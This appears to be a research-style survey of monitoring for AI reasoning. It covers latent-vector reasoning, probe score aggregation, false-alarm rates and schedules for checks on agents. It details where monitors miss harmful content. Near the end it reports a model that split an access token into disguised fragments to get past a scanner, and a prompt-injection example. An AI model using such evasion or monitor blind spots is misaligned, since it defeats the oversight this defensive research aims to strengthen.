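| CODI | 80.0 → 80.0% | 41.8 → 25.6% | 99.8 → 99.8% | 44.6 → 23.5% |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0 → 91.8% | 30.8 → 39.1% | 99.8 → 99.8% | 51.7 → 49.4% |
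| Coconut, fixed tokens | 95.4 → 95.6% | 26.4 → 21.4% | 99.8 → 99.8% | 26.8 → 3.9% |

Coconut and CODI therefore needed their vectors for arithmetic but not for the puzzles. The mixed-stage version of GPT-2, however, did better on arithmetic without the vectors, perhaps because it was trained more on answering after fewer of them.

A model that doesn't need its vectors might still use them when they are available. To test this, the researchers ran the model on one prompt, then on a second prompt with a different answer, and copied activations from the first run into the second at chosen positions. They measured how fully this restored the first run's output, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (full recovery).

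On the puzzles, copying the prompt positions restored most of the output, but copying the latent positions restored none of it. On arithmetic, copying all the latent positions together worked well in GPT-2 for Coconut, the mixed-stage version and CODI, but copying one position at a time had a small effect. In these arithmetic models, the information that decides the answer seems to be spread over several vectors.

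In Llama, copying the latent positions still worked well for CODI but had almost no effect for Coconut, although removing them lowered the Coconut version's score by 21 points. Perhaps the Coconut version needs the extra positions for computation but takes the numbers from the prompt as it answers. The version with fixed tokens showed both of these results too, which fits this explanation.

Aswal and colleagues also amplified the parts of each vector to which the model's error was most sensitive, up to 100-fold. On the puzzles, this flipped more answers than amplifying random parts did, for both Coconut and the fixed-token version of GPT-2. They conclude that a vector's influence is a matter of degree, even where the model doesn't need it. But a vector amplified this much is unlike any that occurs in normal use, so although the experiment is good evidence that the vectors can change an answer,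 it is only weak evidence that they usually help determine it.

### Editing an early vector

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) reach a more positive conclusion in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, which studies models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They argue that latent vectors encode the steps of a solution and that the early vectors are "causal hubs" with an unusually large influence on the answer.

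The removal results fit this poorly. Removing all six latent vectors changed only 10.7% of answers, and removing all but the first changed 8.7%, so keeping the first vector made a difference of only two percentage points.

Targeted edits to a single early vector had larger effects. Rotating it towards a vector that supports an answer changed 21.5% of answers, and moving it a small step in the direction that made the correct answer more likely changed 24.1%. Since these edits changed more answers than removing every vector did, they must have added information that the original vector didn't contain. They show that editing an early vector is an effective way to steer the model, but not that the model makes its decision there. The researchers didn't report the same edits on a late vector, so the results can't show that early vectors matter more than late ones.

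In a third experiment, Chang and colleagues replaced the whole latent sequence with one from another problem. This changed 2.5% of answers, compared with 95% when they transplanted a written trace. They still say the latent transplant transferred a reasoning plan, because it moved the model towards the other problem's answer in 48.3% of cases, compared with 30.0% for text. They don't define this measure precisely. If it counts how often the other problem's answer became more likely, 48.3% is about what chance would produce.

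### Swapping the vectors in a chess model

*The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) compared how much a model depended on its latent vectors before and after reinforcement learning. Kshirsagar first trained Qwen3-14B to explain chess positions in five written sections and suggest a move, then replaced two of the sections with four latent vectors. Reinforcement learning then rewarded legal moves, with larger rewards for stronger ones.

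The experiment changed all four latent positions in five ways and counted how many of 100 suggested moves were legal:

| What filled the four positions | Legal moves before reinforcement learning | Legal moves after |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own vectors | 48 | 58 |
| One fixed average vector | 48 | 58 |
| Random vectors of matching length | 48 | 60 |
| Nothing, with the positions removed | 44 | 57 |
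| Padding tokens | 39 | 53 |
| Vectors of zeros | 1 | 9 |

Replacing the vectors with random ones didn't change the number of legal moves, and removing them changed it only slightly. A larger test on 1,000 positions, run on the model after reinforcement learning, confirmed that removing the vectors did a little harm. Replacing them with zeros caused a collapse, but the model had never received an input of zeros, and random vectors had destroyed the original content without doing any damage, so the collapse doesn't show that the content mattered.

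The vectors also contained very little information about the chess board. Vectors at the same latent position were almost identical across different boards, with an average cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. This was already true before reinforcement learning. Kshirsagar concludes that latent reasoning improved the model by changing its weights during training, not by giving it a scratchpad to use while it answers.

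That is a fair reading for this model, but the model played chess poorly. At every stage of training, it found the best move on only 9 or 10% of boards, about as often as choosing legal moves at random would. It may never have learned to reason about moves, in which case its vectors would contain nothing useful. The study also covers only one training run.

Counting legal moves also misses some of the effect. With random vectors, the model suggested a different move on 18% of boards before reinforcement learning and on 9% afterwards. Some of these changes could be numerical noise, since the final model's score varied from 58 to 61 across separate runs. But the vectors' content may have influenced some choices between legal moves.

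### Why the studies disagree

Differences between tasks explain much of the disagreement. Aswal's team used the same base models, training methods and removal test on puzzles and arithmetic, and only the arithmetic models needed their vectors. After training, a model can answer the puzzles in one pass, while arithmetic problems often require the result of one step before the next can begin. In the chess experiment, the vectors hardly mattered, but the model was also poor at the part of the task that would have required the most reasoning.

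The findings also depend on the type of intervention. Removing a vector tests whether the model needs it, copying one tests whether it carries information about the question, and editing one tests whether someone can use it to change the answer. Most of the evidence in Chang's study that early vectors are influential comes from edits, while the removal results look much more like the sceptical findings.

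Scoring can also make similar results look different. Kshirsagar discusses Switch, a latent reasoning model based on Qwen3-8B whose developers concluded that its vectors help it solve mathematics problems. Replacing the vectors with zeros reduced its accuracy from 100% to 33.3%, skipping the latent step lowered it by 19 points, and substituting random vectors of matching length lowered it by 9.5 points. But the test used only problems that the undisturbed model had solved with latent reasoning, so a changed answer could only lower the score. The chess test counted a new move as a success if it was legal. The 9.5-point drop in Switch's accuracy is therefore fairly close to a different move on 9% of boards.

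Results on removing the vectors still conflict. Aswal's Coconut version of Llama lost almost two thirds of its arithmetic accuracy without them, but removing them changed only about a tenth of the answers in Chang's test. Model size could explain the difference, since larger models may solve more of these problems in one pass. But Chang and colleagues don't say which model or training method produced their figure, so it's hard to tell.

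A monitor that relies only on early forced answers might also mistake a latent model's leaning for a settled decision. Aswal and colleagues cite a study by Li and colleagues (2026), which found that a bias appeared in a latent model's output before a commitment appeared in its internal representations.

### What a monitor could read

The simplest option is a probe on the latent vectors. With six positions or fewer, a monitor could read all of them using very little compute. Reading them all would be safer than choosing one, because the copying experiments suggest that the information is often spread across positions. On tasks like the logic puzzles, a probe at the end of the prompt might be enough. None of these studies trained a probe to detect harmful behaviour, so they don't show how well one would work.

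A monitor could also translate each vector into words by multiplying it by the matrix that the model normally uses to choose tokens, then listing the words with the highest scores. Dilgren and Wiegreffe give an example in which Carmen solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. In the Coconut version of GPT-2, the top word was 30 (the minutes spent on crosswords) at the second latent position, 40 (the minutes spent on sudokus) at the fifth, and 70 (the total) at the end.

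When this model answered a problem correctly, the researchers found a complete worked solution among the ten highest-scoring words at each position 93% of the time, counting solutions that took some of their numbers from the question. The rate for the other three models was 65 to 71%. As a check, the researchers also looked for solutions to five unrelated problems and found at least one only 2 to 8% of the time.

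The method worked much less well on longer problems. For the Coconut version of GPT-2, the success rate fell from 99% on problems with two-step solutions to 38% on those with five-step solutions.

A list of likely words can also contain more than one line of reasoning. In one problem, Bailey received a $5 allowance each week for eight weeks and ended with $100, and the model had to find how much she started with. The correct answer is 100 − 40 = 60. The model answered 140, as if she had lost the $40, but 60 was also among the ten most likely words at the end. A monitor would have found both calculations and had to work out which one the model was following.

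Dilgren and Wiegreffe developed a method that doesn't require a known solution. They propose a calculation that could have produced the number at a latent position, change one of the numbers in the prompt, and check whether the decoded result changes to match. In one problem, Ali has 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer, and the number 17 appears in the vectors. It could have come from 22 − 5, or from 5 + 22 − 10, since 10 is also in the question. The first calculation matched the decoded result in all three tests with changed numbers, while the second matched in only one.

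With this method, the researchers found a solution that passed all its tests for 67% of the problems that the Coconut version of GPT-2 got right. When each step had to pass only one of three tests, the share rose to 93%. The method found such solutions much less often for wrong answers, so a missing solution could be a warning. However, each test requires running the model again, and the researchers used only problems with suitable numbers.

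Even a readable solution may not be the one the model uses. In Aswal's experiments, the GPT-2 version with fixed tokens and no recurring vectors produced readable intermediate results more often than CODI did. A monitor's developers would therefore need to check that changing a decoded step also changes the answer.

A monitor also can't assume that the third vector contains the third step. In Carmen's problem, three calculations appeared at the second position, the fifth position and the end. Cywiński and colleagues (2025), cited by Dilgren and Wiegreffe, studied CODI and found the first two results of three-step problems in the third and fifth vectors. Aswal and colleagues found that the match between a vector's position and the step it contained fell sharply later in the trace for every model. Liang and Pan (2026), who also studied CODI, found that the model calculated the final step as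 it answered, after the latent reasoning had ended, so a monitor that stopped at position K would miss that step.

These decoding methods depend on models that learned from worked solutions, and those models' vectors may keep some of the structure of the text they replaced. A model that learned to reason in vectors from the start might not organise its reasoning in steps that people would recognise. The methods are also used to find single numbers, but a plan to mislead a user may not correspond to any one word.

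The last option is to train a translator together with the model. *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called PLaT that does this. A planner produces the latent vectors, whose number varies with the problem, and a separate decoder turns each vector into up to eight tokens of text. A monitor can read this text at every stage.

However, the text is only one possible reading of a vector. With Llama-3.2-1B on school mathematics, a single decoded attempt was correct for 36.2% of questions, but at least one of 128 attempts was correct for 80.6%. The planner's vectors were the same in every attempt, so all the variation came from the decoder. A monitor that read only one attempt could miss something that another would show.

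The planner also never reads the decoded text, so the text doesn't serve as working memory the way a written chain of thought does. The decoder can therefore leave out information carried in the vectors without impairing the planner's later reasoning. Training the decoder on correct mathematical solutions also doesn't teach it to put a harmful plan into words.

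## How repeated checks during generation become an alarm

A monitor that runs during generation scores every token or sentence, so a 2,000-token trace can produce 2,000 scores. Developers need a rule that turns those scores into a decision to step in or let the model continue. The rule affects which harmful traces the monitor catches and how many harmless ones it flags.

### From many scores to one

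Let s_t be the score at position t, with higher scores meaning more suspicion. The simplest rule looks only at the latest score. Another keeps the highest score so far:

M_t = max(s_1, …, s_t)

A running average gives every score equal weight:

A_t = (s_1 + … + s_t) / t

A sliding window averages only the last W scores, and the monitor keeps the highest window average so far:

B_t = (s_(t−W+1) + … + s_t) / W

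An exponential moving average is similar, but older scores lose weight gradually. The formula is E_t = αs_t + (1 − α)E_(t−1), and a larger α makes older scores lose weight faster. Attention weighting takes a weighted average over tokens, using learned weights.

Here are three invented traces of 200 tokens. In the first two, every token outside the suspicious part scores 0.10, including the last one.

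| Rule | One token at 0.95 | 16 tokens in a row at 0.80 | Every token at 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest score | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Maximum | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Best 16-token window | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.45 |

With a threshold of 0.40, the maximum flags all three traces, the window flags the second and third, and the average flags only the third. The maximum suits a brief signal, such as a single command that deletes a log file. The average suits a weak signal that persists, as in Macar's experiments, where a hint influenced the answer through many small choices. But in a trace ten times as long, the 16 suspicious tokens would raise the average to only about 0.11.

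Averaging scores over a window helps detect short passages because it reduces noise. If the noise in each score is independent, averaging the W scores in a window divides the noise by √W. A signal that fills the window keeps its full height, so it stands out √W times as clearly, which is four times for a 16-token window. A signal on only one token shrinks to 1/W of its height, so in the same 16-token window it stands out a quarter as clearly as it would without averaging. Noise in neighbouring scores is usually correlated, so the real gain is smaller.

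A live monitor compares its running score with the threshold after every check and raises an alarm the first time the score crosses it. The alarm therefore depends on the highest score the trace reaches, whichever rule computes the score. Even a monitor that uses the running average will flag a trace whose average crossed the threshold after five tokens and then stayed below it.

### How false alarms add up

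Suppose each check has a probability f of flagging a harmless trace, and the checks are independent. The trace passes one check with probability 1 − f and all n checks with probability (1 − f)^n, so the probability of at least one false alarm is

F = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If each check wrongly flags 1% of harmless cases (f = 1%) and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm (F) is about 10% over 10 checks, 63% over 100 and almost 100% over 1,000. To keep F at 1% over 100 checks, each check could flag only about one harmless case in 10,000.

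Real scores aren't independent, because neighbouring tokens share most of their context. If all the scores in a trace rose and fell together, 100 checks would produce no more false alarms than one. Whatever the correlation, F can't be lower than f or higher than n × f. Developers can measure F and work out how many independent checks would have produced it:

n_eff = ln(1 − F) / ln(1 − f)

If 100 checks, each with a false-alarm rate of f = 1%, flag 20% of harmless traces, they flag about as many as 22 independent checks would. Smoothing makes successive scores more alike, which is one reason it makes false alarms accumulate more slowly.

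Another way to reduce false alarms is to require two unsafe readings in a row. *Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) used this rule when testing Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate language model that judges text token by token. If each token had an independent 1% chance of a false unsafe reading, about 63% of 100-token traces would contain at least one, but only about 1% would contain two in a row. The actual benefit is smaller because readings on neighbouring tokens are correlated.

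### Resetting the threshold

Developers can also set the threshold for whole traces instead of single checks. They run the monitor on a set of safe traces, record the highest score in each, and choose a threshold that only the permitted share of those scores exceeds. This accounts for correlation between checks without requiring developers to model it.

Raising the threshold to limit false alarms makes the monitor miss more harmful text. Suppose scores on harmless text follow a bell curve. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 1%, a monitor that checks once needs a threshold 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, while one that makes 100 independent checks needs 3.7. If a single harmful token's score averages 3 standard deviations above that mean, with the same spread, the first threshold catches it 75% of the time and the second 24%.

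Zibakhsh and colleagues set thresholds for three monitors on 1,703 safe responses and tested them on 813 unsafe ones. When they lowered the permitted false-alarm rate from 5% to 1%, Qwen3Guard-Stream's detection rate fell from 84.7% to 61.0%. The other two monitors' detection rates also fell by 23 to 24 percentage points.

A threshold also works as intended only if the safe traces used to set it resemble the ones the monitor later checks. For example, a monitor that flags 5% of safe traces could flag about 40% of safe traces ten times as long if the extra text behaved like nine more independent traces.

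### Very long inputs

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, ran into this problem at Google DeepMind while building probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These probes read the user's input, not the model's reasoning, but they have to combine token scores in the same way. The researchers set the thresholds on short prompts, then tested the probes on prompts that were mostly code and often exceeded 900,000 tokens.

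| Way of combining scores | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention weighting | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest exponential moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Sum of maxima | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Sum of maxima, 20 sets of scores | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Best 10-token window, with attention weighting | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The sum of maxima gives each token several learned scores, finds the highest value of each score across all tokens, and adds those values together. The version with 20 sets flagged only 1.1% of harmless short prompts, so its threshold was reasonable for short text, but it was useless for long text. When a probe averages across tokens instead, a 100-token attack in a 900,000-token prompt makes up about 0.01% of the result, which explains why the averaging probe missed nearly everything.

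In tests by Kramár and colleagues, the attention-weighted probe flagged no harmless long prompts and missed most of the attacks, which contradicts their statement that attention weighting raises too many alarms on long inputs. When they also trained it on long prompts, it missed 1.3% of attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless prompts. That training took 22 times the resources, so the window's main advantage is that it does nearly as well after training on short prompts alone.

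The window probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, while the moving average missed 5%. But the moving average flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security, compared with 11% for the window probe.

### Single words that raise the alarm

False alarms can also come from vocabulary. A chemist and someone planning an attack may name the same compound, and a monitor that relies on its highest scores may flag both. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, attribute many false alarms on biological and chemical topics to this. Earlier probes had trained on plenty of harmless expert text and still made the mistake, so the researchers changed how the probe combines its scores:

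1. They average the scores over the latest 16 tokens.
2. During training, they take the mean of the eight highest window averages, so that one high window isn't enough.
3. On harmless training examples, they penalise the probe for uneven scores among the windows it finds most suspicious.
4. When the probe is in use, they smooth the window averages with an exponential moving average (α = 0.1).

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, this raised the share of harmful exchanges detected by 35.55% over earlier streaming probes. The AUROC rose only from 0.974 to about 0.982. It covers every false-alarm rate, including rates that nobody would accept in practice, so a large difference at 1% may change it only slightly.

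The second step protects against isolated words less than it seems to. The windows move forward one token at a time, so a single word falls inside 16 of them and can raise all eight of the highest averages. Much of the protection probably comes from the 16-token average and the penalty. The researchers don't apply the penalty to harmful examples, where it lowered detection. Uneven scores are normal in a harmful exchange because it can contain a request in one place and further details in another.

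The method helped less on more general high-stakes conversations, where it improved on the closest earlier probe by at most 1.1 percentage points in a version of AUROC that emphasises low false-alarm rates. These conversations averaged about 300 tokens, compared with about 3,000 for the biological and chemical ones, so a stray word had fewer chances to appear. The labels were also less precise, which He and colleagues think partly explains the smaller improvement.

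Their 1% rate comes from a threshold they chose using the harmless test examples. This is a fair way to compare probes, but it doesn't show that a threshold chosen in advance would keep the rate at 1%.

### Step by step or all at once

A monitor that waits for the end of a trace can use the conclusion to judge the steps before it. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, compared this with checking each step as it arrives. They had three frontier models each solve 79 difficult physics questions in numbered steps. Of the 237 solutions, 107 contained a mistake the model had made on its own.

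Eight language models served as monitors. In one condition, they read the whole solution and named the first false step, if there was one. In the other, they saw only the problem and the solution up to the current step, and judged that step. A solution counted as flagged if the monitor flagged any step.

| Measure, averaged over monitors | Whole solution | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.637 | 0.614 |
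| First false step named correctly | 0.261 | 0.196 |
| Flawed solutions missed | 0.383 | 0.422 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed solutions that a monitor flags and the share of sound solutions that it passes. Guessing gives 0.5, so the monitors were not very good in either condition. Balanced accuracy rose to 0.796 when they were also given the correct answer alongside the whole solution, but a monitor that runs before the model has answered will rarely have the correct answer.

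Yeadon and colleagues point out that false alarms accumulate when any single objection flags the whole solution. Under this rule, the monitor DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged about 82% of sound solutions. A false-alarm rate of 16% per step would be enough to produce that over ten independent steps. But it flagged 92% of sound solutions when it read them whole, so repeated checking can't be the main reason for its false alarms.

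The averages also suggest that the lower accuracy came mostly from missed mistakes, since they imply that the monitors flagged about 35% of sound solutions in both conditions. The instructions may have contributed by telling the monitor to assume that someone had already checked the earlier steps. A monitor that overlooked a mistake in step 3 therefore had little reason to report it at step 7, when its consequences might be easier to see.

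The researchers say the two conditions weren't matched for cost or information. Checking step by step hid the later text, split the solution into pieces and required many more decisions, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these changes. They treat the difference as a sign that monitoring during generation can be harder than tests on finished traces suggest, but not as a measure of how much harder. The solutions were also polished, numbered explanations, which are probably easier to check one step at a time than a reasoning trace with digressions and corrections.

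### When the first alarm comes

In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) measured how far into a response different monitors raise their first alarm. They used prompts designed to get around the safety training of Qwen2.5-32B and checked its responses every 32 characters. Four of the monitors were probes on Qwen2.5-32B's activations. The other two were language models that read the text: the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that the researchers fine-tuned for the task.

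| Monitor | Harmful responses detected | Median position of first alarm | Safe responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average | 90.8% | 29.1% | 8.1% |
| Probe, latest token | 61.8% | 25.7% | 14.5% |
| Probe, best 16-token window | 91.3% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| Probe, attention weighting | 82.4% | 15.4% | 4.7% |
| Fine-tuned text monitor | 57.5% | 15.8% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 94.8% | 3.4% | 5.8% |

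The window probe detected about as many harmful responses as the averaging probe and raised its first alarm in half the time. On complete responses, the averaging probe had a slightly higher AUROC (0.982 compared with 0.971). A developer who compared the probes only on complete responses would therefore have picked the one that is slower and raises more false alarms in live use.

The false-alarm figures are rough. The test contained 172 safe responses, so 1.7% is three of them and 5.8% is ten. The researchers set the thresholds using only 28 safe responses, so each one counted for 3.6 percentage points. Differences between the monitors' false-alarm rates may therefore partly reflect where the thresholds happened to fall.

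The median position is calculated only from the responses that a monitor detected, and it doesn't show whether the alarm came before the harmful content. An alarm 3.4% of the way through may be triggered by the opening words of a model that is about to comply, or by the request itself.

Even the lowest false-alarm rate in the table could be too high when harmful responses are rare. If one response in 1,000 were harmful, the window probe would raise about 19 false alarms for every real one.

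Most of these results concern answers, not reasoning traces. Guan and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched on, passing its text through the 32-billion-parameter model to use the same probes. The window probe detected only 58.7% of harmful responses and flagged 5.8% of safe ones. Qwen3Guard-Stream, which was not given the reasoning, did about as well, detecting 59.9% of harmful responses and flagging 8.3% of safe ones.

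In another test on this reasoning model, the monitors had to predict whether the response would be harmful before the response began. Among traces written for the same prompt, the window probe's AUROC was 0.597, while Qwen3Guard-Stream, this time given the reasoning, reached 0.798. The written reasoning evidently contained information that the probe missed, but the probe used activations from a model that hadn't written the text. A probe on Qwen3-4B's own activations might have done better.

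The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), by Ant Group's Sing Team, describes a probe that scores every token and uses the highest score as the score for the whole response. One stray peak can therefore distort the result, so the team gave more weight in training to tokens that the probe currently scores as risky. This trains the probe to lower its highest scores on safe responses. Averaged over three benchmarks, the AUROC for individual tokens rose from 0.923 with equal weighting to 0.948.

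SingProbe flagged only 0.01% of responses to ordinary requests, such as school mathematics, programming and general instructions, and the version with equal weights had the same rate. Those requests contain few of the sensitive terms that caused probe errors in He's study, so the figure doesn't show how often SingProbe would flag responses to a chemist's questions.

In the report, SingProbe is also better than Qwen3Guard-Stream at locating unsafe tokens, with an AUROC of 0.948 compared with 0.899 at most. But Zibakhsh and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard-Stream did better on Qwen3-0.6B, detecting 84.7% of unsafe responses at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with 71.8% for SingProbe. The size of the monitored model may explain the difference. A probe can use only what the model's activations contain, and a model with 0.6 billion parameters probably represents harm less clearly than the larger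 one in the report. The two comparisons also used different measures, and each team was testing a system of its own.

### What the checks cost to run

A probe adds little computation because it reads activations the model has already computed. Guan and colleagues estimate that their window probe needs about 4.5 million arithmetic operations for an exchange of 440 tokens, while Qwen3Guard-Stream needs about 3.4 trillion, roughly 750,000 times as many. The advantage disappears if a developer has to run the text through a second large model to get the activations, as in the tests on Qwen3-4B.

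This estimate assumes that the text monitor processes each token once. A monitor that restarts from the beginning at each of n evenly spaced checks processes (n + 1)/2 times as much text as one that reads the finished trace once. For 100 checks, that is about 50 times as much. Qwen3Guard-Stream avoids the repetition by storing its earlier computations, which uses memory.

Operation counts exaggerate the difference users would notice, because much of the time per token is spent moving the model's weights through memory. Zibakhsh and colleagues measured the delay on a single graphics card serving one user, with Qwen3-0.6B generating the text. Their own system, ToRA, runs a slightly modified copy of the model's upper layers alongside the original layers and shares their weights and stored computations.

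| Monitor | Added time per token | Added memory at 8,000 tokens | Unsafe responses detected at a 5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SingProbe | 1.2 to 1.7% | 6 MiB | 71.8% |
| ToRA | 2.8 to 4.0% | 9 MiB | 83.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 84 to 89% | 2,049 MiB | 84.7% |

Qwen3Guard-Stream nearly doubled the time because it was as large as the model it monitored. The same monitor would add a much smaller share of time when monitoring a model 50 times its size. ToRA depends on computing capacity that is idle when a device serves one user, so its overhead could be higher on a busy server.

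Developers can also combine the two kinds of monitor. Kramár and colleagues let a probe decide the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost, but the margins of error were wide and overlapped for most of the settings they compared. In measuring error, they weighted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a developer more worried about missed attacks would need different cutoffs.

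## Where in a trace to place monitors

To stop a harmful action, a monitor has to run after the model's decision becomes detectable and before the model acts. Some traces have thousands of tokens between those two points, and others have almost none. Developers can't tell in advance which kind they will get, so they need a monitoring schedule that works reasonably well for both.

### Five schedules

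| Schedule | What it can catch | What it misses | Reasoning saved by an alarm | Suitable monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first token | Decisions that follow from the prompt | Decisions that form during the reasoning | All of it | A probe, or a text monitor that reads the request |
| After the first few hundred tokens | The same, plus decisions that depend on how the trace opens | Results of later calculations, changes of mind | Most of a long trace, little of a short one | A probe or a small text monitor |
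| At regular intervals | Decisions at any stage, up to one interval late | Decisions that the model acts on before the next check | Whatever remains | A probe, or a text monitor that processes each token once |
| Just before each action | Late decisions and reactions to new information | Harm spread over several actions, if the monitor sees only one | Little before the action, everything after it | A strong text monitor that can hold the action back |
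| The whole trace at the end | Late decisions and patterns spread through the trace | The chance to prevent earlier actions | None | A large language model or a person |

Resampling can't fix false alarms from a check before the first token. Later in the trace, a developer can discard a flagged continuation and generate another, which may pass. But the activation at the last prompt token depends only on the prompt, so a probe there will give practically the same reading on every attempt. If a chemist's harmless question triggers the probe, each new attempt will trigger it again. The developer needs another response to an alarm, such as having a stronger monitor read the trace.

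A check after a fixed number of tokens falls at different stages in traces of different lengths. The first 300 tokens make up 30% of a 1,000-token trace and 3% of a 10,000-token one. Developers can't schedule a live check at a set percentage of the trace, because nobody knows how long a trace will be until it ends.

Regular checks avoid this problem, but each extra check adds to the false-alarm rate for the whole trace.

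For a model that only answers questions, the last two schedules are the same. Its only action is the answer, so a developer can hold the answer back until a monitor has read the whole trace. The schedules differ for agents, which may act many times before the trace ends.

### A worked example

Suppose the decision is fixed before the reasoning in 30% of harmful traces, by the midpoint in another 50%, and later in the remaining 20%. A check catches 90% of decisions that are already fixed. If the decision isn't fixed yet, the monitor has nothing to detect, so it flags the trace only as often as it flags harmless ones, which is 1% of the time. If S is the share of decisions already fixed when the check runs, the share of harmful traces it catches is

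D = 0.90 × S + 0.01 × (1 − S)

The table shows how many of every 100 harmful traces a single check catches:

| When the decision becomes fixed | Harmful traces | Check at the start | Check at the midpoint | Check at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning | 30 | 27.0 | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| By the midpoint | 50 | 0.5 | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| Later | 20 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 18.0 |
| Total | 100 | 27.7 | 72.2 | 90.0 |

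The end check does best in any example built this way, because S can only rise as the trace goes on. Real monitors don't always improve later in the trace. The tool-call probes, for instance, did worse shortly after the reasoning began than before it. The example also assumes that a monitor can't detect anything until the decision is fixed, although a probe might detect that the model is leaning strongly towards harm.

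Running all three checks catches 97.5% of harmful traces if the monitor's mistakes are independent, but only about 90% if it misses the same traces every time. With independent mistakes, the checks also flag 3% of harmless traces. For a fair comparison, an end check alone that flags the same 3% catches about 96% of harmful traces, if the scores on harmless and harmful traces follow bell curves of equal width. The earlier checks therefore barely improve detection here, and their main benefit is that some alarms come sooner.

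Early checks also save some computation. If the traces are equally long and an alarm stops generation, the start check saves 27.7% of the tokens in harmful traces. The midpoint check saves 36.1%, because it stops far more traces and still cuts each one in half. All three checks together save about 51%. But if only one trace in 1,000 is harmful, the combined saving is about 0.05% of all the tokens the model generates, so saving tokens is a poor reason to check early for rare harms.

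### When the model acts before the end

Now suppose each harmful trace contains one harmful action, and in half of these traces it comes before the end. For example, the model might send a file to an outsider three quarters of the way through, then spend the rest of the trace writing a report. In the next table, an alarm counts only if it comes before the harmful action. The end check runs just before the last action.

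| Decision fixed | Model acts | Harmful traces | Start | Midpoint | End | Before the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning | 25% of the way through | 10 | 9.0 | 0 | 0 | 9.0 |
| Before reasoning | 75% of the way through | 20 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 0 | 18.0 |
| By the midpoint | 75% of the way through | 20 | 0.2 | 18.0 | 0 | 18.0 |
| By the midpoint | At the end | 30 | 0.3 | 27.0 | 27.0 | 27.0 |
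| Later | At the end | 20 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Total caught in time | | 100 | 27.7 | 63.2 | 45.0 | 90.0 |

The end check still detects 90% of the harmful traces, but half of its alarms come too late to prevent the harm, and it now does worse than the midpoint check. After a late alarm, the developer may still be able to revoke a password, restore a backup or stop the model from doing the same thing again.

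Regular checks can also come too late if the interval is long or the monitor is slow. Suppose the model acts w tokens after its decision becomes fixed, the monitor checks every d tokens, and the model writes another l tokens before the verdict arrives. If the decision is equally likely to become fixed at any point between two checks, the chance that a perfect monitor responds in time is

(w − l) / d

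with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. For w = 300, l = 100 and d = 400, the chance is 50%. Making the model wait for each verdict reduces l to 0 and raises the chance to 75%. Halving the interval to 200 tokens raises it to 100%, even if the model doesn't wait.

w varies widely. Qwen3-4B often kept writing for hundreds of tokens after its answer had settled, and in such cases checks every few hundred tokens would usually come in time. When the choice settles near the end of the trace, as in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, it is much safer to tie the check to the action than to a token count.

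### Agents that act over many turns

An agent reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and reasons again, sometimes for hours. Each tool result adds text that the agent didn't write and that no earlier check could have covered. In an example from Korbak and colleagues, a model that reads a web page with hidden instructions may write, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A monitor that read only the user's request would have found nothing to flag.

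Each turn therefore needs its own check. The last token of a tool result is a new pre-generation position, so a probe can take a reading there before the agent starts to reason about the result. However, the tool-call experiments described earlier tested a single choice, and a probe trained on such data may work less well late in a long session.

Checking every action also causes more false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions and the errors are independent, about 40% of harmless sessions with 50 actions will trigger at least one false alarm. A developer could reserve the strictest check for actions that are hard to undo. If each session had three such actions, about 3% of harmless sessions would trigger one.

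Some harm isn't visible in any single action. Suppose an agent copies a customer database to a test server to investigate a fault. An hour later, it opens that server to the public so a contractor can see a page layout. Each action has an ordinary explanation, but together they expose the customers' data. To catch this, a monitor would need a record of the copy when it checked the later change.

OpenAI describes two incidents of its own in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a post about a model that can work alone for very long periods. In one, the model found that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to the problem it was working on, and it tried to recover them. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an access token. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them when the program ran, so the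 scanner could not detect the whole token.

OpenAI presents this as a case in which each step can look acceptable even though the sequence is not. It is a less convincing case for reading the whole session, because the model said in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was avoiding the scanner. The safeguard that failed searched for a pattern of characters. A monitor that read the reasoning for that one step could have caught the evasion.

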